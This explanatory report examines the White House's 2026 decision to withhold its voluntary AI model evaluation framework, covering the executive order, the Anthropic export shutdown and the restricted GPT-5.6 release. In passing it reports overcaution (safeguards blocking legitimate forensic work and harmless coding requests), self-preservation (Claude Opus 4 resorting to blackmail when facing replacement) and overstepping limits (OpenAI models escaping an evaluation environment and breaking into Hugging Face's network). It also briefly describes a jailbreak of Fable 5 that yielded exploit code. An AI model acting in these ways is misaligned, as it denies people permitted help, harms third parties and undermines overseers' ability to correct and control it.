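# The White House decision to keep its August 2026 AI evaluation framework secret

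## The June 2026 order and what it classifies

In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a document setting the terms on which AI developers give the US government early access to their most capable models. It then decided to show the document only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which cited three people familiar with the discussions. Critics object that the presidential order calling for the document classified the tests behind the scheme but not the document itself, and that outsiders cannot judge rules they haven't read.

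President Donald Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal departments and agencies. This one, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long and mostly about computer security. Agencies must strengthen the security of their own networks, set up a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws, and prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only Section 3 covers early access to models.

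Section 3 arose from a concern about who first gets AI models that can find security flaws in software. Anthropic released one such model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that a bank or hospital can use such a model to find and patch flaws in its own systems, and an attacker can use the same model to break in.

The signed order was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). Trump had rejected that draft because he worried it would stifle innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences, both in Section 3. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14,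 and the signed order allows up to 30. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the scheme's drafters had to consult.

### The agencies

Section 3 of the order gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to build a secret test and design a voluntary framework. The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) was to act through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency. The Secretary of Homeland Security was to act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian bodies defend their networks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service explainer for members of Congress, gives the deadline as 1 August.

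The Treasury is an odd choice for a lead role in finding and fixing models' security flaws. Before the signing, an industry source asked why it would lead work that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would typically do, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. The Brennan Center says the Treasury was filling a gap, because CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader. The Treasury knows bank security, but the Brennan Center doubts that it has the expertise to run a government-wide effort on AI.

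The order gives no lead role to two other bodies that matter to what follows, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Department of Commerce. ONCD is a White House office, created by Congress, that coordinates national policy on cyber security. Section 3 lists its director among the officials to consult, as the channel to the White House Chief of Staff. In practice, ONCD came to represent the framework publicly. It held the closed meeting of 4 August at which more than ten companies went through the document, according to a Chinese-language report by 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The same report describes ONCD's head, Sean Cairncross, as leading the work jointly with the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce, with no single official in charge, which is a larger role for Commerce than the order gave it.

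ONCD's place in the government also means that anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers federal agencies. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* page shows that it accepts such requests. It does not handle requests for the White House Office, a separate body made up of the president's immediate staff, because courts have ruled that the Act does not cover that office. FOIA would not have applied to a framework held only by those staff.

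The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, not to be confused with CISA) is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, and is part of NIST. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that CAISI already had voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluated models before release. Earlier agreements had given NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements made no provision for public transparency about the testing. The June 2026 order does not name CAISI, and it mentions NIST only as a body to consult. It moved the job of setting the test from a civilian standards body to a group in which an intelligence agency has the decisive voice.

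### Which models count

Section 3(a) requires a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score and compare models. The officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and falls within the scheme. Because the order does not otherwise define the term, coverage depends on whether a model scores above a threshold that officials would set later, on a test that the public would not see. Only cyber capability counts, so a model that was dangerous in some other way, say in biology, would not be covered on that ground.

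The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows the passage about the threshold. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War, but does not need their agreement. Hickok takes this to mean that the director makes the final decision on whether a given model meets the threshold. Read strictly, the "determination" is the setting of the threshold, and under Section 3(b) developers ask "the Federal Government", with no agency named, whether a particular model qualifies. The difference may be small in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold largely settles which models meet it. On either reading, the NSA helps design the whole scheme and its director decides what counts as covered. Section 3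 does not give the director power to stop a release or make the NSA the only agency that receives the models.

It is unusual to define a policy's reach with a secret test. State laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois use thresholds of computing power, as the law firm Mintz (2026) observes. A developer can calculate whether the computing power used to train a model exceeds a threshold, but it has to ask whether the model meets a secret test. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies would have some access to the test. The order itself provides only for sharing "assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

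Hickok, a critic of the order, gives a decent argument for keeping the test secret. An adversary who could study the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But she objects that secrecy prevents academics, journalists and smaller AI companies from finding out where the threshold lies, how officials chose it or whether they apply it evenly. Even people whose job is to defend critical infrastructure may not know.

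### What the framework had to contain

Section 3(b) led to the document at the centre of the dispute. It required officials to design, "with AI developers", a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for a limited time, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that would be able to use the model early.

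The access in the middle item comes with conditions, which the order lists only by subject: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mostly protect the developer. A frontier model is worth a great deal of money, and its weights (the trained numbers that make it work) can be copied like any file. A company handing one over would want to know how the government will guard it against hackers, what will stop an official or contractor from stealing it, what agencies may do with it, and who may hear about the results. The order leaves the actual terms to the unpublished framework.

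The Congressional Research Service also saw a risk on the government's side, because collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems makes those systems a more attractive target.

The order doesn't define "trusted partners" either. Their early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as its example. Section 2 similarly tells CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. None of this provides a criterion for choosing one hospital or bank over another. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and no provision requires them to give reasons or publish a list.

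### When the 30 days run

Reports differ on what the government's 30-day access period precedes. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* describes access for up to 30 days before models "are released", without further detail. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes government previews before models go to the public. The Brennan Center uses both descriptions in one article.

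Under the order, the government would have access to the models for up to 30 days before the date on which developers plan to release them "to other trusted partners". Release to the general public is a separate event, for which the order sets no date. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access.

Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September. Under the order's limit, the government's early access ends by 1 October, when the developer can give the model to a trusted partner such as a power company. The public might get it the same day or three months later. "Thirty days before release" is a poor guide to how long the public might wait, because it leaves out the trusted partners' early access, which has no time limit. The wait could also be shorter than 30 days, since that is a maximum and the order sets no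 minimum. The order has no provision for what happens if the government hasn't finished testing by the deadline.

Officials may have departed from this timetable when they wrote the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covers the document's leaked contents, refers to a 30-day "pre-release" review, but "pre-release" could mean before either kind of release.

### Classified and merely unpublished

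Classification is a formal legal status that an authorized official gives to information after judging that its disclosure would damage national security. People then need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see the information, and passing it to anyone else can be a crime. A document can be unpublished without being classified, in which case officials may share it with some companies and not others, or publish it whenever they choose.

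The order explicitly classifies the benchmarking process, but the threshold's status is slightly less clear. Axios reported that the threshold is classified too, and that officials will share it only "as appropriate". In the order's text, "classified" describes the process, and "assessments" are what will be shared as appropriate. However, the threshold comes out of the classified process, and even Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework, treats it as secret. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) shows that the group left the "classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds" out of its request.

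The order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it, so withholding it broke no term of the order. On 3 August a White House official defended the secrecy on the same grounds, telling Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Hickok's reason for hiding the benchmark is harder to apply to the framework. Unless the framework repeats details of the test, knowing how long officials may keep a model or who may log in to it would not help an attacker learn which exploits the government can detect.

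The government later took a firmer position. Under FOIA, an agency must release a requested record unless an exemption applies. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and the U.S. government relied on it for that purpose in an unrelated case, in its *Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law* (2026). On 30 October, ONCD invoked Exemption 1 and two others to withhold all seven pages of the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of ONCD's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. Invoking Exemption 1 seems inconsistent with the official's August remark. Perhaps someone classified all or part of the document after 3 August, or perhaps the official was speaking loosely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim.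 The order itself does not classify the framework, so if the framework is classified, some official made a separate decision to classify it.

### What "voluntary" means

Under Section 3(c), officials cannot treat the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that a company would have to meet before building a new AI model or making it available to others. The order therefore does not legally require developers to submit a model, and it sets no penalty for refusing. A developer that takes part and disagrees with the government's findings seems free to release the model anyway.

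The clause limits only what officials can claim Section 3 allows. It does not forbid the government to restrict a model under another law, and Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, in a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.

Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If the government kept a model for 45 days or let its details leak, a developer that took part could not sue under the order alone. It would need a contract or another law to rely on, and outsiders cannot check whether the framework provides anything of the kind.

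The framework's voluntary status helps explain how the document could stay private. Federal agencies normally have to publish binding regulations, and usually a draft for public comment. A voluntary framework, on its face, avoids those steps. Protect Democracy complains that the government has not identified any statute as the basis for the framework. The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States.

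Observers disagree about how voluntary participation is. The Congressional Research Service worried that major developers could decline, leaving gaps in coverage. A legal commentary on Mondaq argued that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational harm could make participation close to mandatory. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the arrangement amounts to "soft compliance" because a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model poses a national security risk. The June directive to Anthropic makes this second concern more credible than the first. It also shows that the pressure comes from the government's existing powers over exports, not from Section 3.

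## June and July 2026: model reviews without published rules

Officials had until 1 August to write the framework. Meanwhile, the government reviewed frontier models without a published procedure, and in June it restricted new models from two companies. On 16 June, the Brennan Center suggested that the first restriction might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Critics later judged the framework's secrecy in light of what happened during these eight weeks.

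### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo mentions no legal authority for the instruction, but an administration usually doesn't need to cite one to decide what its own testing unit publishes.

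CAISI had never published most of its work. The Miami Herald reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but NIST's list of its publications includes only a handful of assessments of named models. Two covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Another was a pre-release test of a model, run jointly with the UK's AI safety institute when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

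On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

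The pause was partial. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on 8 July and later published it. The assessment revealed nothing about an American company's unreleased product, since anyone could already download the model. It's unclear whether or when the pause ended. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) was still asking why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports, and he complained that CAISI refused to publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese models.

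CAISI had been losing influence for months. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. CAISI's testers still helped resolve both of the cases that followed.

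### The Anthropic shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that blocked requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

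Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used export control law, which sometimes requires companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States. Commerce can also send a single company a private notice, called an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to semiconductor exporters about customers in China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

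The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. According to the Reuters story, which the Miami Herald carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the Act's power over emerging technologies.

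The trigger was narrower than the stated reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise with other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position.

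Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. He also said that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. A published CAISI report could have shown whether the two accounts are compatible.

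The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. For a foreigner inside the United States, the rules require a "release" of technology. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might train a copy of the model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a method known as distillation. The essay finds this reply weak because export rules already exclude the machine-readable form of a program from the release provision, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

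Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved its deployment. Three days after launch, the government forced it offline. Amazon's finding may have changed officials' minds, or Commerce may have applied a different standard from the officials who did the testing. The government had published no standard against which to check either explanation, which makes it harder to predict how the framework would work.

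On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions about this in a letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, what the criteria were for restoring access, and who would decide.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after nineteen days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick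 warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited commitments by the company, including one to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Outsiders therefore know roughly what Anthropic offered, but not what standard the government used to judge that sufficient.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The stated reason was security, and a source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials made the request without invoking any legal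 power.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing the model to the government for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but hadn't expected limits this tight.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of companies. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Publicly, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also says that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the model from people who needed it, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted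 the limits because it considered them the best route to a wider release within weeks.

CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited launch. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

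The White House official was right that the order does not authorize preclearance. But OpenAI agreed to the limits within two weeks after Commerce took a competitor's models off the market. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. His answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

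### Drafting with three companies

ONCD was also preparing the framework. The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that ONCD sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly sent back edits. Axios also reported that the three companies had commented on a draft before the deadline. The talks were under way by the start of July, when The Next Web (2026) summarized a Financial Times report on them. According to that report, officials worried less about harm to consumers than about the military and intelligence services of China, Russia or other adversaries using the models, which was also Lutnick's reason for acting against Anthropic.

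Consulting these companies was not improper in itself, since the order called for developers' involvement and these three had the technical knowledge to say what would work. But they were also among the companies the order was most likely to cover. Outsiders would need to see the drafts to know whether the companies' edits made the rules more practical or more favourable to themselves at the expense of smaller competitors.

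None of the three had publicly argued for secret rules. After its models came back, Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" set in regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led, industry-funded organisation to test frontier models before deployment (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

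### The Hugging Face breach and the demands for rules

Later in July OpenAI reported a security incident that made the question more urgent. During an internal evaluation, its models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network, though nobody had told them to. CyberScoop identifies the company as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI later described how autonomous agents had coordinated during the incident.

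On 30 July, two days before the deadline, fifteen people wrote to Trump about the breach. Most worked for advocacy or research groups, and the first signatory was Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they called for an investigation with independent auditors, followed by "a clear rules-based process" for assessing the risks of advanced AI. They credited OpenAI for reporting the incident, but argued that it exposed how little the government could see of what frontier models can do. They also cited two older examples from Anthropic, the hacking ability of Mythos and a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement.

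The breach is a stronger argument for oversight of AI companies' internal testing than for review before release. The models broke out while OpenAI was evaluating them in-house. A government review that starts at most 30 days before a planned release could easily come too late to prevent a similar breach. The signatories' demands went beyond pre-release review to include transparency rules on internal capabilities, testing and incidents.

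Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, made the most detailed demand, but they missed the deadline. Their U.S. Senate letter (2026) is dated 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was finished. They asked for "a public, durable, and technically grounded framework" backed by statute, and for answers to nine questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Some of the questions concerned matters that the Anthropic and OpenAI cases had left open. The senators asked whether a company could rebut the government's findings or appeal, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and what law allowed officials to tell a company informally to change its model. They also asked how officials recorded these informal instructions.

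The senators mainly argued that some customers will switch to Chinese models if they can't predict when Washington will cut off an American one. They also pointed out that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown, but this is weak evidence, and they didn't name the company. If they meant Z.ai, investors had another reason to buy, because four days after the shutdown it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open model at the time.

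They also noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American models' safeguards hindered the forensic work. This example is more concrete, though it concerns overcautious safeguards rather than unpublished rules. The senators suggested that American companies were overcorrecting because they didn't know what the government wanted. Fable 5 gives that some support, since the classifier that Anthropic added during its negotiations with the government blocked harmless requests more often.

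The senators published their letter on 4 August, the day ONCD held a closed meeting with AI companies. Their accompanying press release was titled *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

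## 3 to 5 August 2026: the decision not to publish

The White House never formally announced that it would keep the framework secret. On Monday 3 August an official said the document was finished. On Tuesday administration staff showed it to a group of companies. By Wednesday several news outlets had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the public would not see it.

### An announcement without details

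The Information was the first to report the Tuesday meeting. Five people told it that the administration had invited staff from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to review the completed framework. Another person said that ONCD would host the meeting, and that the invitation mentioned "next steps" and an unspecified related event.

A White House official then told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official added only that the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

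Other reporters learned no more that day. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that the meeting would take place, but did not describe the framework's contents. CNA's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the meeting without specifying who would attend. Spokespeople for the White House and the three companies declined to comment for Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

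The government's claim that it met the deadline is fairly well supported. In October it had to list the records it was withholding from Protect Democracy, and according to Bot Mutiny the list includes a Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. This date also comes from the government, but officials gave it in a lawsuit, where a false description could get them into trouble with a judge.

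### What the official conceded

Axios reported on 3 August that policymakers had expected to see details of the framework because the June order did not classify it. "Just because things are unclassified", the official told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The remark most naturally means that the framework was unclassified that day and the White House was choosing to withhold it. Protect Democracy's complaint treats it as an acknowledgement that the framework is not classified. But it was an offhand remark to a reporter, not a formal ruling on classification. The official spoke of "things" in general, and Axios did not print the question. The public doesn't know who the official was or whether that person had checked the document's status.

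The administration's conduct the next day fits the natural reading, though. Staff from at least six large companies and some smaller ones came to go through the framework. No report of the meeting mentions that they needed security clearances, as they would have for a classified document. Some may have held clearances anyway, so this supports the reading but doesn't prove it.

If the framework was unclassified, the official gave no reason for withholding it and asserted only that the administration was free to do so.

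The remark also did not settle whether outsiders could obtain the text under FOIA. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a FOIA request for the framework by 5 August, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). He called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records".

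### Who was in the room

The administration published no list of attendees, so the names come from reporters' sources. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with "a variety of smaller companies". She did not list Google, but Nolan and the Daily Signal both placed it at the meeting. The presence of these six large companies is reasonably well established, but none of the reports named the smaller ones.

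Reports differ on the number of companies. 高 put it at more than ten, without giving a source. A source told Nolan that only a handful were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework, and Semafor also wrote of "a handful". The counts may differ because there was more than one session. Axios described "staff-level meetings", so more than ten companies could have visited that day while only a few sat in any one room.

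The attendees' rank is also slightly uncertain. Axios and The Information described a meeting for staff, whereas the Daily Signal called the participants executives. Both descriptions could fit the same person, since a company's head of policy is a staff member and an executive. None of the reports places a chief executive at the briefing, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had visited the White House the week before, according to *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also been in Washington that week, meeting Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

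### Reading without copying

Axios later reported that the White House did not allow attendees to scan or photograph the framework, so even the companies in the process were "essentially relying on memory". Axios did not say whether they could take notes.

Seven pages is short enough to read in a meeting, but lawyers usually want to check the exact wording of terms that protect a company's model. Attendees could describe provisions to reporters but had no copy to leak, so the public knows the framework mainly through paraphrase.

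Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had sent back their edits to the draft in late July, according to a Politico report relayed in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). They could therefore compare what they saw on 4 August with what they remembered of the draft, or with their edits if they had kept them. There is no sign that Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia had seen a draft.

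This seems to contradict Semafor's report on the morning of the briefing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework". Semafor's sources most likely meant the finished version. If so, the three companies that had helped draft it didn't know before the meeting which of their edits it included.

Reporters also disagreed about whether the text was final. Forlini called it "the current draft" and said it was unclear whether officials had finished, while Axios later called the version shown in August the "final copy". Two people familiar with the meeting told the Daily Signal that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others replied that the framework would change as the technology changed. Officials had probably completed a version by the deadline and expected to revise it.

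Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting "agreed to the proposed arrangement", but she did not attribute this to anyone. No company announced that it had joined, and the White House had declined the day before to say when companies would start using the framework. A company could attend a briefing and raise no objection without agreeing to submit a model, so it is safer to say only that the six companies saw the framework.

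### How the decision became known

Reuters noted that the White House's statement on Monday did not say whether it would publish the framework, and by Tuesday morning the White House had still not commented on the question to Semafor. After the briefing, Axios reported, citing three sources familiar with the discussions, that there was no plan to release the framework and that only companies in the process would receive details. The White House declined to comment.

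Semafor reported on Wednesday, citing people familiar with the meeting, that officials had privately told the companies the framework would not be published. This was firmer than having no plan to publish, which could have meant the administration was still undecided, because it showed that a decision had been made.

The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same attendees, so their reports aren't necessarily fully independent. Only 高 wrote that the White House had confirmed that details would go to participating companies and not to the public, but 高 named no official and quoted no statement. This conflicts with Axios' report that the White House declined to comment, and Axios is the better source on its own dealings with the White House. 高 may have turned the anonymous reporting into an official confirmation.

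Later events support the anonymous sources' account. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. In October, ONCD refused to release it.

### What the administration had answered

In the reports from these three days, nobody in the administration defended the decision under their own name. The closest thing to an on-the-record statement was a Monday statement, which Reuters attributed to the White House, that the testing details were finished. Everything else came from unnamed officials or people briefed on the meeting. The table separates the White House's statements, including those by unnamed officials, from what other sources told reporters.

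| Question | What the White House had said by 5 August | What unnamed sources had told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Official declined to describe them | Partial descriptions from people briefed on the meetings |
| Start date | Official gave none and said talks on "next steps" were under way | No date |
| Participants | "Many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with no names | Six large companies and some smaller ones attended the briefing, but it was unclear who would take part |
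| Trusted partners | No names or criteria | Unclear, including whether foreign governments could qualify |
| Reason for secrecy | None given, and no reply to Semafor's question | National security and the document's evolving nature, according to the Daily Signal |

The White House kept quiet about trusted partners. When Axios asked the European Union and the United Kingdom about early access for foreign governments, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond to several requests. Their silence doesn't show whether Washington had offered them anything.

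The Daily Signal reported that people had offered the two reasons in the last row as defences of the secrecy, but did not say who, so the reasons may not have come from the administration. The official who spoke to Axios on Monday could easily have cited national security if that was the real reason, but instead stressed that unclassified material need not go to everyone. An unclassified document can still contain sensitive passages, but that is a better reason to black out those passages than to withhold all seven pages.

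The other reason, that the framework was still evolving, is weaker. Government agencies often publish a document and then revise it, and the White House had just told reporters that this one was complete. Expected revisions may explain why officials didn't want outsiders to hold them to particular wording, but not why they withheld the version that companies were supposed to use in the meantime.

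### The promised public event

At the same briefing, officials told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked about it. In Forlini's slightly different account, attendees "floated the idea" of a future event, perhaps to continue the discussion. Semafor is more likely to be right about where the idea came from, because ONCD's invitation had already mentioned a related event.

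The event does not appear to have taken place in August. Protect Democracy's complaint, filed on 1 September, includes a dated account of the administration's actions on AI. It covers the June order, the Anthropic directive, the July launch of the clearinghouse for software flaws and the 3 August announcement, but no public event about the framework. The group might have missed or left out a minor event, but one meant to publicize the framework would have been hard to miss, and it would have helped the group's case by showing officials promoting a document they refused to release.

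Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Officials may have combined the promised event with this meeting, but it took place a month late and was about a new agreement.

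## What reporters learned about the framework's contents

Within hours of the 4 August briefing, people who had attended or heard about it were describing the framework to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gave the fullest account, and the Wall Street Journal, Politico and Reuters published others within a day. These and later reports describe about ten features of the seven-page document but quote almost none of its wording.

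### Which models count as covered

According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Sources told Axios that the framework doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

The Wall Street Journal described a narrower framework that covers closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). This version, like the June order, would leave out a model whose dangers lie outside hacking, so it is probably closer to what officials meant, though the document may still use the phrase "national security risks".

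The "state-of-the-art" standard also changes over time. A model that matches today's best would qualify, but it might not if its developer held it back for a year and competitors overtook it, even though it would be just as good at hacking. A fixed test score would avoid this problem, and the June order called for a threshold on a classified test. It's unclear how that threshold fits with the looser definition, which one source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, a September story, described as the government telling industry, in effect, "you know what I mean". Officials may have meant the definition to tell companies roughly when to come forward, and the test to settle individual cases.

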